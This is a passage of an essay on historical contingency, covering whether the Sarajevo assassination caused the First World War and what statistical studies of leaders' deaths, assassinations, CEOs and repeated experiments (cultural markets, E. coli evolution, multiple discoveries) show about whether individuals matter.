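Structural arguments usually assume that a suitable trigger will come along. Richard Ned Lebow, in his chapter for Goertz and Levy, describes how McGeorge Bundy, President Johnson's national security adviser, used a Vietcong attack on an American barracks at Pleiku in 1965 to argue for the sustained bombing of North Vietnam. Bundy later said he had thought of such attacks as streetcars. They were so frequent that if he had missed one, he could have used the next.

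Lebow thinks that Sarajevo was more than one of many interchangeable triggers for war, because the assassination changed what the governments in Vienna and Berlin were willing to do. Earlier in June, Austria-Hungary was starting a diplomatic campaign in the Balkans, with no talk of war. After the murders, many officials believed that the empire would lose its standing as a great power unless it responded with force. The killing of a royal heir also angered Emperor Franz Josef and Kaiser Wilhelm, who had considered Franz Ferdinand a friend.

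The assassination also removed the most powerful opponent of war in Vienna. Franz Ferdinand expected a war with Serbia to bring in Russia, and thought such a war would destroy the Habsburgs, the Romanovs or both. He also wanted peace so that he could reorganise the empire once he inherited it. Conrad von Hötzendorf, the Austro-Hungarian chief of staff, had repeatedly called for an attack on Serbia, and the archduke had helped stop him.

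Lebow cites a counterfactual from the historian Samuel Williamson in which Potiorek, who supported war, dies and Franz Ferdinand survives. This would have required only a small change in events, since both men were in the same car and Princip said afterwards that he had meant to shoot Potiorek too. Franz Ferdinand could then have joined István Tisza, the Hungarian prime minister, in urging restraint. The emperor would probably have listened, because Franz Ferdinand and Tisza disliked each other and agreed on almost nothing else.

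Lebow argues that the assassination may have persuaded Bethmann Hollweg, the German chancellor, to take a risk he had always refused. He believed he couldn't fight without the support of the Social Democrats, Germany's largest workers' party, and they would support only a war that looked defensive. Sarajevo made Austria-Hungary the victim, and Russia's mobilisation then allowed him to present Germany as the target of Russian aggression. The crisis also let him and the Kaiser move towards war in small steps. At first they only had to promise to support an ally, and they expected Russia to back down as it had in 1909.

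Lebow says that all of these effects were probably necessary for the war. That seems too strong, because another crisis in which Russia mobilised first might also have persuaded the Social Democrats to support the war. His point about Franz Ferdinand is harder to answer, since few possible triggers for a war would also have removed its leading opponent.

He adds that Germany's fear of Russian railways and Austria-Hungary's fear of Serbia coincided by chance, since they had largely separate causes. Serbia became a serious threat only after Italy seized Tripoli, in modern Libya, from the Ottoman Empire in 1911, which encouraged the Balkan states to attack the Ottomans too. If the Balkan wars had come a few years earlier, Germany would probably have told Austria-Hungary to keep the peace. But Germany's fear was likely to last until about 1917, which left about three years for another trigger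 to occur.

In *The Sleepwalkers* (2012), Christopher Clark traces the war to choices that politicians, diplomats and soldiers made in Belgrade, Vienna, Berlin, St Petersburg, Paris and London, and he declines to blame one government above the others. For example, the French president, Raymond Poincaré, encouraged Russia to stand firm when he visited St Petersburg in July 1914, and Russia began preparing its army before Austria-Hungary had declared war on Serbia.

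If a general war required several governments to take the more dangerous course, any one of them could have prevented it by holding back, so it was easier to avoid than it looks. But their choices depended on one another. Russia was firmer when it could count on France, and Austria-Hungary was bolder when Germany had promised support. Having more decision-makers also means that more people can start a crisis.

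### The chance of a general war by 1924

Lebow makes a strong case that there would have been no war in the summer of 1914 without the assassination. Britain was preoccupied with Ireland, France was on the defensive, and Serbia was struggling to control the territory it had just conquered in Macedonia. He disagrees with the structural view mostly about how likely a similar crisis was to become a general war in the next ten years.

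Suppose, to use invented rates, that without the assassination the chance of a general war was 5% a year. The chance of war within ten years would then be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, and Europe might well have avoided it. At 20% a year, the chance would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and Princip probably changed little except when the war began.

The best evidence for a low rate is the number of crises that ended peacefully. France and Germany confronted each other over Morocco in 1905 and 1911. Austria-Hungary came close to war with Serbia and Russia after annexing Bosnia in 1908. It considered attacking Serbia in December 1912, spring 1913 and October 1913, and decided against it each time. German chancellors rejected their generals' demands for war in 1905 and 1912. Assassination was a familiar tactic among radicals, but the historians Gordon Martel and James Joll, quoted in the Washington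 Free Beacon, note that no earlier killing in living memory had caused a major international crisis.

Nine peaceful years, from 1905 to 1913, are much more likely at 5% (about 63%) than at 20% (about 13%). But 1914 is evidence too, and a war that year was four times as likely at the higher rate. Putting the two together almost cancels the difference:

| Invented yearly chance of general war | Chance of nine years of peace, then war in the tenth | Chance of war within a further ten years |
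|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.2% | 40% |
| 20% | 2.7% | 89% |

Someone who first thought the two rates equally likely would now give the lower one a probability of about 54% and the higher one 46%. They would then estimate the chance of war by 1924 at about 63%.

This assumes that each year was independent of the others and that the rate was constant, which is certainly wrong. Some peaceful settlements made later crises more dangerous. Russia gave way over Bosnia in 1909, and its leaders felt so humiliated that they resolved not to give way again. German leaders drew the opposite lesson and expected Russia to back down in 1914. Counting 1909 only as evidence that Europe could manage its crises therefore makes the peace look safer than it was.

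Lebow thinks the danger might have faded after 1917. A revolution could have kept Russia busy at home. Franz Ferdinand, who would have become emperor when Franz Josef died in 1916, planned to reduce Hungary's power, and the resulting quarrel might have left Austria-Hungary unable to fight. Once the Schlieffen Plan was plainly useless, German generals would probably have had to plan for defence, and would have gained nothing by striking first.

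Jack Levy draws the opposite conclusion from the same deadline. He argues that if German leaders believed they would soon lose their chance of winning, they would have created another pretext first. Lebow's evidence that the Kaiser and the chancellor shrank from responsibility for starting a war counts against this, but both men might have overcome their reluctance more easily as 1917 approached.

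War within a decade could have been likely even if the danger had faded after a few years. If the chance of war had been 20% a year for three years and 3% a year for the next seven, the chance over the decade would have been about 59%. A general war by 1924 was probably more likely than not, but far from inevitable, and the estimate depends heavily on how desperate German leaders would have become in 1915 and 1916.

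### A later war with different results

A war that began in 1918 might have gone very differently. Lebow supposes that Germany would have given up the Schlieffen Plan and stayed on the defensive in both east and west. He thinks Britain would have remained neutral without an invasion of Belgium. The French would have exhausted themselves attacking German positions in Alsace, the Russians would have failed in Prussia, and the powers would have made peace on roughly their old borders. Each step is reasonable, but Britain might have joined the war to save France even if Germany had not invaded Belgium.

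Niall Ferguson reaches a similar result by supposing that war began in 1914 but Britain stayed out. He argues that Germany would have won a limited war and settled for leading a European federation, and that Europe would probably have avoided the Bolshevik Revolution and the Second World War. His argument depends on Germany's aims having been modest before Britain entered the war, which Fischer denied.

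In his later book *Archduke Franz Ferdinand Lives!*, Lebow imagines a world without the assassination. The Washington Times (2014) reports that he describes two alternative histories, one better than what happened and one worse. He therefore avoids Evans's complaint about writers who imagine only one future.

Even if a general war was nearly certain, its consequences might not have been. Suppose a war had a 90% chance of breaking out by 1924 and, if it did, a 20% chance of bringing communists to power in Russia. The chance of communists taking power this way would then be only 18%.

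The political scientist John Mueller makes a similar point about the Second World War, which he thinks would most probably never have happened without Hitler. Hitler survived a gas attack in 1918, and in 1923 the man marching next to him in the Munich putsch was shot dead. If the First World War had been fought a few years later, different men would have been in different trenches, and there is no reason to expect it would have produced the same German leader.

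Lenin's case also depends on his health. The tsar fell about two years and seven months after the war began. If a war had started in August 1920 instead and the tsar had fallen after the same interval, the revolution would have come in March 1923. Lenin had a stroke that month that took away his speech, so if his illness had followed the same course, he could not have persuaded his party to take power.

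## What happens to countries and companies when leaders are replaced by chance

Strokes forced Lenin out of politics, and they had nothing to do with how well the Soviet Union was doing. Most leaders leave office in other ways, which can depend on the economy. American voters are more likely to re-elect a president in a boom than in a recession, and coups are rarer when growth is high. Researchers who compare a country's growth under successive leaders can therefore mistake a cause of the change in leadership for its effect.

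Suppose growth switches at random between 0% and 4% from year to year, and a country removes its leader after every year of 0%. Growth in the next leader's first year averages 2%, so each new leader seems to add two percentage points, even though leaders have no effect in this example. The same problem occurs in real countries, but it is smaller. Easterly and Pennings (2020), in *Leader Value Added*, estimate that when growth is one percentage point lower, the chance of a change of leader that year is half a percentage point higher.

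### Fifty-seven deaths

Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, avoided the problem by studying leaders who happened to die. Their data covered 1,108 national leaders in 130 countries from 1945 to 2000, of whom 105 died in office. They left out the 28 who were assassinated, because assassins may be reacting to the state of the country. Of the remaining 77 leaders, 65 died of natural causes and 12 in accidents. Harold Holt of Australia, for instance, drowned while skin-diving, and Don Stephen Senanayake of Sri Lanka was thrown from a horse. Jones and Olken had enough growth data to study 57 of these deaths.

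The leaders who died were on average eight years older than a typical leader in power, but were otherwise broadly similar. Growth in the preceding years did not predict a leader's death, which supports the assumption that the timing was random.

Growth changed sharply after some leaders died. China's economy grew by 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong in the period the data cover, and by 5.9% a year after he died in 1976. Mozambique's shrank by 7.7% a year under Samora Machel, who had nationalised all private land, and grew by 2.4% a year after he died in a plane crash in 1986. But in many of the 57 cases growth hardly changed, and a list that long would probably include a few large changes even if leaders made no difference.

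For each death, Jones and Olken compared average growth in the five years before and the five years after, leaving out the year of the death. They then tested whether these changes, up or down, were larger than usual. The average change, which was almost zero, could not show whether leaders affected growth, because growth should rise after a bad leader dies and fall after a good one does.

Jones and Olken's first test, a Wald test, compares actual changes in growth with the changes expected from normal variation. If leaders don't matter, the difference between two five-year averages has a variance of 2σ²/5, where σ is the standard deviation of the country's yearly growth. In these countries σ was about 6 percentage points, so a change of √(2 × 36/5), or about 3.8 points, would be ordinary. They divided the square of each actual change by the variance expected for that country, and averaged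 the results to get a number they call J. It should be close to 1 if leaders don't matter, and higher if they do.

The second test makes fewer assumptions about how growth behaves. It ranks the change in growth around each leader's death against the changes around all other years in the same country's history. If leaders matter, the changes around their deaths should cluster near the top and bottom of the ranking rather than spread evenly across it.

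| Leaders who died | Number | J | Chance of such a result if leaders don't matter (Wald test) | The same, rank test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57 | 1.31 | 5.7% | 1.7% |
| In office at least two years | 47 | 1.39 | 3.9% | 0.4% |
| Autocrats | 29 | 1.62 | 1.9% | 4.0% |
| Democrats | 22 | 1.00 | 46% | 10.6% |

Jones and Olken checked their result by pretending that each leader had died five or six years earlier than he did, and found nothing unusual at those dates. They also shifted the post-death period two years later to skip any turmoil after the death. The rank test for all leaders then gave a p-value of 0.17, which is weak evidence, although the Wald test hardly changed. Overall, the evidence that leaders affect growth is good but not overwhelming.

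The size of the effect follows from J:

Effect = √((J − 1) × σ² / (5 × (1 − ρ)))

Here ρ is the correlation in quality between one leader and the next. If ρ is zero, the effect is √(0.312 × 36/5), or about 1.5 percentage points. A leader one standard deviation better than average adds that much to growth every year, which would make the country about 16% richer after ten years. If successive leaders tend to be similar and ρ is 0.5, the estimated effect is 2.1 points. In Kellogg Insight's *Do Leaders Matter?* (2007), Jones said the finding surprised him and Olken because they had expected to find effects only on narrower policies.

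### Autocrats and democrats

Jones and Olken found an effect of about 2.1 points a year among autocrats, but none among democrats. The effect was strongest in regimes without political parties, though only nine of the deaths fall in that group. Inflation also changed more than usual after autocrats died. These results fit Byman and Pollack's claim that leaders matter more when power is concentrated in their hands.

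However, finding an effect in one group and none in another doesn't establish that the groups differ, particularly when one of them has only 22 deaths. Easterly and Pennings used a different method and found that the standard deviation of leaders' contributions to growth was 1.35 points in autocracies and countries in transition, and 1.04 points in established democracies. The gap is in the direction Jones and Olken would expect but small enough to be due to chance.

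### What a null result would have shown

If J had been 1 for all leaders, Plekhanov would have had some support, but less than it might seem, because Jones and Olken measured the difference between a leader and the person who took over. If a dictator with complete control of the economy were succeeded by a deputy with the same opinions, their data would show no effect. A null result could therefore have meant that leaders were powerful but replaceable.

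A null result for growth would also have been compatible with fairly large effects that growth data are too noisy to reveal. With 57 deaths, J has to reach about 1.33 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If leaders' effects had a standard deviation of one percentage point a year, which is large, the expected J would be only about 1.14, so the Wald test would usually miss them. Nor would a null result for growth have shown whether leaders change a country's laws or foreign policy.

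The positive result is more informative because it implies that leaders affect growth, that successive leaders differ enough for the effect to be detectable, and that a change of leader has a large effect compared with an average event in the same country.

### Assassins who succeeded and assassins who missed

In a later paper, *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2009) compared successful and failed assassination attempts on national leaders from 1875 to 2004. Attempts are more likely in troubled countries, but once somebody has fired a gun or set off a bomb, luck largely decides whether the leader dies. Hitler, for example, survived the 1939 bombing of a Munich beer hall because he left early. Of the 298 attempts, 59 killed the leader. The main comparison used only attempts in which the attacker's weapon went off.

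A country whose autocrat died was 13 percentage points more likely to move towards democracy the following year than one whose autocrat survived. Assassinations of democratic leaders had no comparable effect on institutions. Successful assassinations tended to intensify small conflicts already under way, and there was weaker evidence that they shortened major wars.

The 13-point gap is between successful and failed assassination attempts, so it could partly reflect the effects of failed attempts. An autocrat who survives a bomb may well arrest his opponents and put off reform. Either way, whether the assassin hit his target affected the country's institutions. But the comparison can't be applied directly to Sarajevo, because Franz Ferdinand was an heir, not yet a ruler, and his death mainly affected the decisions of governments, both his own and foreign ones.

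### Which leaders made the difference

Easterly and Pennings accept that leaders matter for growth in general, but ask whether anyone can tell which leaders do. They remove whatever affected the whole region that year, then treat the remaining growth under a leader as the sum of that leader's effect, a lasting effect of the country, and noise such as good harvests or errors in the statistics. In their data, noise was by far the largest of the three, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points a year, compared with 1.3 for leaders and 0.65 for countries.

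In simulations where each leader's true effect was known, estimating it from average growth during the leader's time in office gave a typical error of 3.2 points. Assuming that every leader had no effect gave a typical error of only 1.5 points, and the study's own best method reduced it to 1.3.

Their method shrinks each leader's record towards the average. Ignoring lasting differences between countries, the record gets a weight of

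L² / (L² + N²/T)

where L is the standard deviation of leaders' effects, N is that of the noise and T is the number of years in office. Suppose L is 1.5, N is 5, and a president governs for six years in which growth beats the regional average by three points. The weight is 2.25/(2.25 + 25/6), or 0.35, so the best estimate of the president's contribution is about one point. The 95% range runs from −1.3 to +3.4, so the president may even have slowed growth down.

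Easterly and Pennings assessed 646 leaders and could not distinguish the leader's contribution to economic growth from zero for 602 of them. Seretse Khama, Botswana's first president, ranked best, and Raoul Cédras, whose 1991 coup in Haiti led to crippling sanctions, ranked worst. Dwight Eisenhower and Richard Nixon were rated bad for growth, partly because the method compares the United States with Europe, which was growing fast at the time. Autocrats were not over-represented among the 44 leaders with detectable effects, because growth in their countries is noisier, which makes a leader's effect harder to identify.

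Deng Xiaoping, who led China's turn towards markets after Mao, is one of the 602 leaders. China's growth has been very erratic, and it was also high under most of the country's other leaders in the data. Easterly and Pennings concede that their method underestimates the effect of leaders like Deng and Nelson Mandela, who may have changed their countries permanently. If a reform also raises growth under later leaders, the method can attribute that growth to the country instead of the leader who made the reform. A historian may have good reasons to think that Deng mattered a great deal, but China's growth rate while he was in charge is not strong evidence for it.

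Rizio and Skali (2020), in *How often do dictators have positive economic effects?*, published in The Leadership Quarterly, looked at 133 countries between 1858 and 2010 for autocrats who were good for growth, as admirers of strong rulers often say Deng and Singapore's Lee Kuan Yew were. By chance alone, about 2.5% of autocrats should appear significantly good for growth and 2.5% significantly bad. In the data, 3.3% appeared significantly good, which is close enough to be luck, and 6.8% appeared significantly bad, which is too many to be luck.

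The second figure is weaker evidence against autocrats than it looks, because in this version of the analysis Rizio and Skali compared growth under each autocrat with the average across all countries and years. If autocracies grow more slowly for reasons such as weak property rights, more of their leaders will fall below that average regardless of who they are.

Rizio and Skali also examined growth just before and after these leaders took office. Growth fell when the "bad" autocrats arrived, but this is partly to be expected, since they were picked out because growth was poor during their years in office. Picking out the "good" autocrats for high growth should likewise have produced a jump when they arrived, but there was no significant one. They seem mostly to have taken over economies that were already growing quickly. The absence of a jump is probably the most convincing result in the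 study, because the selection bias should have made one more likely to appear.

### Shuffling the leaders

Deaths in office are rare. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, propose a test that has far more data because it can use every change of leader. They measure how much of the variation in an outcome is associated with who was in charge. Then they shuffle the order of the leaders within each country many times, keeping the length of each term the same, and count how often a shuffled order fits the outcome better than the true one.

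For example, suppose leader A governs for two years in which growth is 5%, and then leader B governs for one year in which it is 1%. The true order fits the growth figures perfectly. If the order is shuffled so that B comes first, A's two years include one of 5% and one of 1%, and the fit is much worse. One country with two leaders isn't enough to show that leaders matter, since there are only two possible orders, but the method becomes useful with many countries. A long boom or slump unrelated to leaders should fit the shuffled orders about as well as the true one, so it doesn't count as evidence that leaders matter.

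The test assumes that the outcome doesn't influence when leaders leave. Berry and Fowler used simulations to argue that any such influence matters little in the cases they studied, but the deaths are still a cleaner experiment. The two methods broadly agree. Berry and Fowler found that national leaders affect growth, more so in autocracies. American state governors affected crime and public finances but not general prosperity, and they found no evidence that mayors had a similar influence. Sports coaches had the largest effects. *Looking for Leadership in Historical Context* (Smith and Gray, 2021) adapts the test for premodern records.

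Hereditary succession is another way that chance selects leaders. In *History's Masters*, a 2025 paper in Econometrica, the economists Sebastian Ottinger and Nico Voigtländer studied European monarchs from the tenth to the eighteenth century. They measured each ruler's ability with ratings that a scholar made in the early twentieth century. Hindsight could have biased those ratings, because a king whose country prospered is likely to look clever. They therefore used differences in ability that came from inbreeding, which had built up over generations of marriages between relatives and tended to produce less able rulers. States did better under more able rulers, except where a parliament limited the ruler's power.

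This supports William James's view that society doesn't decide who is born a genius or a dunce. It also bears on Engels's belief that a suitable person always turns up when one is needed, because a hereditary throne went to the next in line whether or not he was suitable.

### Chief executives

Companies also change leaders for reasons connected with performance, since boards dismiss chief executives when profits fall. *How much do leaders matter?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, cites a 2010 estimate that chief executives explain 14% of a company's profitability. In another study it cites, chief executives credited themselves with 30% of their firm's performance, and directors credited them with 40%.

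Even 14% could be too high. Suppose a company has four chief executives in twenty years, each for five years, and its yearly profits vary purely at random. Some of the four will be luckier than others, and on average the differences between them will appear to explain 3/19, or about 16%, of the variation in profits. Researchers try to correct for this, but Markus Fitza argued in the Strategic Management Journal in 2014 that earlier studies had not done enough, and that much of the effect they reported was hard to tell apart from chance. Timothy Quigley and Scott Graffin replied in 2017 that, with a better statistical model, the effect was still much larger than chance would produce. Fitza disputed this. Berry and Fowler, whose shuffling test deals with the same problem, found little evidence that chief executives affect their firms' performance.

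In *Managing with Style* (2003), Marianne Bertrand and Antoinette Schoar instead followed top managers who moved from one large American company to another. If a manager buys up rivals at both companies, the habit may belong to the manager. Bertrand and Schoar found such habits in how managers invested, borrowed and made acquisitions. Some managers were also associated with higher profits at each company.

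But a board that already wants to buy up rivals may hire someone known for doing it. In *Managers with and without Style* (2013), Edward Fee, Charles Hadlock and Joshua Pierce found that company policies changed no more than usual after chief executives left for reasons unrelated to the company's condition, such as death or ill health. Larger changes followed other departures, which suggests that boards often decide on a new direction first and then choose someone to carry it out. In that case the manager's style may be real, but the board's decision caused the change.

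Investors sometimes treat a chief executive's death as important. Bruce Johnson and colleagues found in 1985 that share prices tended to rise when a company's founder died suddenly, presumably because investors thought some founders had stayed too long. But share prices reflect what investors expect, and investors can be wrong about the successor.

Morten Bennedsen, Francisco Pérez-González and Daniel Wolfenzon used Danish records in *Do CEOs Matter?* (2020) and found that profits and investment fell when a chief executive was in hospital. The absence of other senior managers had no similar effect. These findings are compatible with Berry and Fowler's, because hospital stays measure how much the job matters rather than how replaceable the person is. A company can suffer when nobody does the chief executive's job for several weeks, and still do just as well under any of a dozen permanent replacements.

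### Averages and rare events

A standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points in leaders' effects on annual growth could arise in different ways. Most leaders might make a moderate difference, or nine out of ten might make none while the tenth raises or lowers growth by about 4.7 points a year. In the second case, Plekhanov would be right about nearly every leader but badly wrong about a few.

Growth is also convenient to study because it can be measured in every country every year. Wars are much harder to study this way. Jones and Olken found no unusual change in armed conflict after the 57 deaths, but they warn that conflicts may be too rare for their test to detect an effect. Suppose, with invented figures, that half of all leaders run a 0.2% risk of a major war each year and the other half run a 2% risk. The five years after each of the 57 deaths add up to 285 years, so we would expect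 about three such wars. That is far too few to reveal the tenfold difference in risk between the two groups of leaders. Growth data might not reveal it either, because the two groups' countries could grow at the same rate in years without a war.

Statisticians may have to remove the most extreme events so that a handful of years don't dominate the results. Easterly and Pennings dropped every year in which income per person rose or fell by more than 40%, which removed 0.2% of their data. Some of the largest swings came during Rwanda's genocide in 1994 and in Iraq during the Gulf War. Excluding such years makes sense when estimating a leader's usual effect on growth, but people who ask whether leaders matter often have years like those in mind.

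These studies also don't cover someone like Petrov, who happened to be on duty on one particular night, or the head of an AI company facing a decision that nobody has faced before. There are no similar cases to average, so historians have to go back to asking who else could have been in that position and what that person would probably have done.

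## Do small differences grow or fade when history is repeated?

A country's history happens only once, so Jones and Olken had to compare leaders' deaths across many countries. Researchers in other fields have started several histories from the same point to see whether they turn out alike. Their results are directly relevant to the aggregation argument, which depends on small departures from a trend cancelling out.

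### Songs in parallel worlds

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts set up a website where people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. They ran two experiments with 14,341 participants in all. In each, the site randomly assigned every visitor to one of nine "worlds". In eight of them, visitors could see how many times earlier visitors to the same world had downloaded each song. In the ninth they could not, so its downloads showed how much each song appealed to people who chose independently.

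Popular songs took a larger share of downloads in all eight worlds where visitors could see the counts, and the same song could do much better in one world than in another. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. Within a single world, visitors seemed to agree on which songs were good, so anyone who saw only that world could easily have thought its hits were inevitable.

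In the second experiment, the site listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across the page. *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets* (Salganik and Watts, 2009) reports that a visitor's chance of listening to the most popular song rose from about 20% to almost 50%. The differences between worlds grew by about half, though this increase fell just short of the usual standard for statistical significance. In a third experiment, older and more international visitors favoured different songs, but the overall results were similar.

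The sociologist Arnout van de Rijt doubted that such differences would last. His argument in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* (2019) depends on how strongly people follow a majority. Suppose a share x of people, more than half, have so far chosen option A over option B. In the Pólya urn, the next choice is A with probability x, so A's lead has no tendency to shrink. The lead tends to shrink if the probability is lower than x and to grow if it is higher.

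In his example, only 15% of people would choose A if left to themselves, but 95% of the first group happen to choose it. If people in the next group give equal weight to their own tastes and the crowd's choices, 55% of them choose A. If the groups are the same size, A's overall share falls to 75%, so 45% of the third group choose it. The share keeps falling towards 15%.

Van de Rijt then tried this with seven pairs of options, including pieces of music, wallpaper designs and imaginary election candidates. He gave the less-liked option in each pair a false lead of about 93% to 7%, and the better-liked option overtook it in all seven cases. But in another version, participants could choose only between options that two randomly selected earlier participants had picked. Many people therefore could not choose the better-liked option, and the less-liked one stayed ahead in two of the seven cases.

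He also found that in 15 of the 16 song worlds with visible counts, the ranking moved closer to the independent ranking as the experiment went on. In the second half of the first experiment, the correlation between the two rankings averaged 0.78, almost exactly the value expected if visitors had ignored each other. In the second experiment, where influence was stronger, it averaged only 0.66 against an expected 0.75, so the correction was less complete.

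These findings are compatible with the original ones, because Salganik and colleagues measured a song's share of downloads and van de Rijt measured its rank. A song can come first in every world and still have twice as many downloads in one as in another.

### Opinions that changed sides

In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) applied the same design to politics. They asked 4,581 Democrats and Republicans whether they agreed with statements on 20 unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers. In eight of the ten worlds, participants could see which party had been more likely to agree so far.

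In the simpler of their two experiments, this information more than doubled the average gap between the parties. It also made it unpredictable which party would take which side. On 13 of the 20 issues, Democrats were more likely than Republicans to agree in some worlds and less likely in others. The party gap among the first ten people to answer correlated at 0.67 with the gap among everyone who followed. Opinions in the worlds without influence predicted that later gap less well (the paper gives the correlation as 0.18 in one place and 0.43 in another).

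Macy and colleagues found no sign that the worlds were converging, but they had designed the experiment to make a lead hard to reverse. Participants saw only which party was ahead, so a few people who broke with their party did not weaken the signal until the other party took the lead. This setup is fairly realistic, since most people know which party supports a policy but not by how many points. In the second experiment, participants first had to predict the parties' positions for a chance to win $100. They paid more attention to the content of the statements, and the independent worlds became a better guide than the early answers.

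The researchers deliberately chose issues on which people had weak opinions. Their results therefore suggest that parties could have swapped sides on a new, technical question, but not that they could easily have done so on abortion.

### Gould, Conway Morris and the bacteria

Stephen Jay Gould wrote in 1989 that if evolution ran again a million times, he doubted "that anything like *Homo sapiens* would ever evolve again". The palaeontologist Simon Conway Morris disagreed. According to National Geographic's *History restricts and guides the evolution of innovations*, he thought life could take many routes but had few possible destinations, so a second run would differ mostly in minor details. His evidence was convergence, in which separate lineages evolve the same solution, as octopuses and vertebrates did with their similar eyes. In *Evolution* (2010), he pointed out that the two main groups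 of single-celled organisms without a nucleus had each evolved a rotating tail to swim with.

Gould thought nobody could perform the experiment, but the biologist Richard Lenski had begun a small version of it in 1988. He founded twelve populations of the gut bacterium *E. coli* from a single ancestor and gave them all the same limited supply of glucose. His laboratory freezes samples every 500 generations and can revive them later. *Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) describes the results after more than 65,000 generations. All twelve populations grow faster than their ancestor and have larger cells. They have often acquired mutations in the same genes, but the exact changes in the DNA are rarely the same.

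The liquid the bacteria grow in also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally can't live on when oxygen is present. After about 31,000 generations, one population evolved the ability to do so, and its numbers rose several-fold. None of the other eleven had evolved this ability by 2018.

The ability to use citrate might have required a single, extremely rare mutation that could have happened in any population at any time, or it might have depended on earlier mutations. Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008), in *Historical contingency and the evolution of a key innovation*, tested these explanations by reviving frozen samples from different points in the population's history and letting them evolve again. If a single rare mutation were enough, the date of the sample should not have mattered. But they found no citrate users among 8.4 trillion cells of the original ancestor, or among 9 trillion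 cells grown from samples of the first 15,000 generations. The ability evolved again only in samples from generation 20,000 onwards, and even then only occasionally.

The twelve populations test what Beatty called unpredictability, since they started out identical, while the frozen samples test causal dependence. The citrate result supports Gould on both counts. The early mutations that made citrate use possible did not spread because of its benefits, since no cell could use citrate yet. *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment* (Leon, D'Alton and colleagues, 2018) found that timing mattered too. Citrate use would have been slightly helpful at the beginning, but cells better at using glucose would have crowded it out. Citrate use later became harmful, then helpful again once that competition eased.

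Other researchers have since produced more citrate users by selecting for them intensely, so the other eleven populations may be slow rather than incapable.

Another experiment with Lenski's bacteria supports Conway Morris. Researchers took a sample from each population after 2,000 generations and moved it from glucose to another sugar, maltose. At first some samples grew much better than others, but after another 1,000 generations they grew almost equally well.

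Blount and colleagues surveyed 51 laboratory studies and found that populations often reached similar overall performance through different genetic changes. Closely related populations were the most likely to evolve alike. How much Gould and Conway Morris disagree therefore depends partly on how specifically an outcome is described, since evolution may be likely to produce eyes but unlikely to produce humans. Conway Morris's examples also can't show how common convergence is, because a list of traits that evolved repeatedly leaves out those that evolved only once, such as the elephant's trunk.

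### Discoveries made more than once

Lists of simultaneous discoveries have the same problem. *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently, including calculus (Newton and Leibniz), natural selection (Darwin and Wallace) and the telephone (Bell and Gray). Ogburn and Thomas reasoned that every generation has about as many able people as the last, so what people invent depends mainly on the knowledge and tools they inherit.

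Robert Merton, a sociologist of science, claimed in *Singletons and Multiples in Scientific Discovery* (1961) that scientists normally make the same discovery independently of each other, and that discoveries made by only one person need explaining. Scientists often abandon a project when someone else publishes first, so many discoveries credited to one person would soon have been made by another. Merton still gave genius some role. The physicist Lord Kelvin had a part in at least 32 multiple discoveries, so replacing him would have taken many people.

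Merton and Elinor Barber studied 264 multiple discoveries, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. The historian Derek de Solla Price showed in 1963 that chance could produce much the same pattern. He imagined 1,000 blindfolded men each reaching for one of 1,000 apples at random. On average, 184 apples have two men reaching for them and 61 have three. But 368 have only one, and another 368 have none. If discoveries worked like this, 58% of those made (368 out of 632) would have had a single discoverer, and many others would never have been made.

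Price's model doesn't refute Merton, because it leaves out the fact that scientists may drop a problem when they hear that someone else has solved it. But it shows that there could be a long list of discoveries made independently by more than one person even if many other discoverers had no substitute. Cases in which the first discovery had little effect are better evidence of whether a discoverer was replaceable. Gregor Mendel published his laws of heredity in 1866, and hardly anyone noticed until Hugo de Vries and Carl Correns reported similar results in 1900. Historians dispute how much the two men owed to reading Mendel, but the case suggests that without him, others would have discovered the laws about 34 years later.

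Whether two people made "the same" discovery also depends on how the discovery is described. Thomas Kuhn, the historian of science, named twelve people who had grasped essential parts of the conservation of energy by the mid-nineteenth century, and remarked that no two had said the same thing. Newton and Leibniz both invented calculus, but Leibniz's notation was easier to use, and British mathematicians who kept to Newton's fell behind the rest of Europe in the eighteenth century.

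Simultaneous discoverers usually have a lot in common. Darwin and Wallace were both English naturalists who had travelled in the tropics and read Malthus on population. Their agreement is good evidence that someone in Victorian Britain would have thought of natural selection, but we can't infer from it whether a society with a different past would have reached the same idea. People who argue that AI would have developed similarly without its present leaders are making the first kind of claim.

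### Civilisations that developed apart

The Americas come closer to a separate run of history because they had almost no contact with the rest of the world between the end of the last ice age and 1492. People there independently invented farming, cities, kingship, taxes, organised priesthoods and, in Mesoamerica, writing and a symbol for zero. The Spanish who arrived in Mexico could recognise its emperor, markets and tax collectors.

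But not everything converged. The Incas governed millions of people without writing and kept their records on knotted cords. In Mesoamerica, people made small clay animals with working wheels, yet archaeologists have found no carts. The usual explanation is that the region had no horses or oxen to pull them, so porters and canoes carried the goods. This probably explains most of it, but not the lack of wheelbarrows. Europeans had carts for thousands of years before they commonly used wheelbarrows, so even a simple, useful extension of an idea isn't automatic.

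Carts, like the bacteria's use of citrate, needed an earlier event to make them worthwhile. Horses had lived in the Americas but died out around 10,000 years ago. The lack of horses, a structural force that constrained every later Mesoamerican ruler, therefore resulted from an extinction that might not have happened.

There are also few separate runs to compare. Archaeologists commonly name six places where states arose independently: Mesopotamia, Egypt, the Indus valley, China, Mesoamerica and the Andes. These places were chosen because they produced states, so they can't show how often farming societies do. People in the New Guinea highlands began farming about 7,000 years ago and still had no states when Europeans arrived. Even in an unbiased sample of six societies, all six would produce states about 5% of the time if each had only a 61% chance of doing so.

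### How far the results apply to politics

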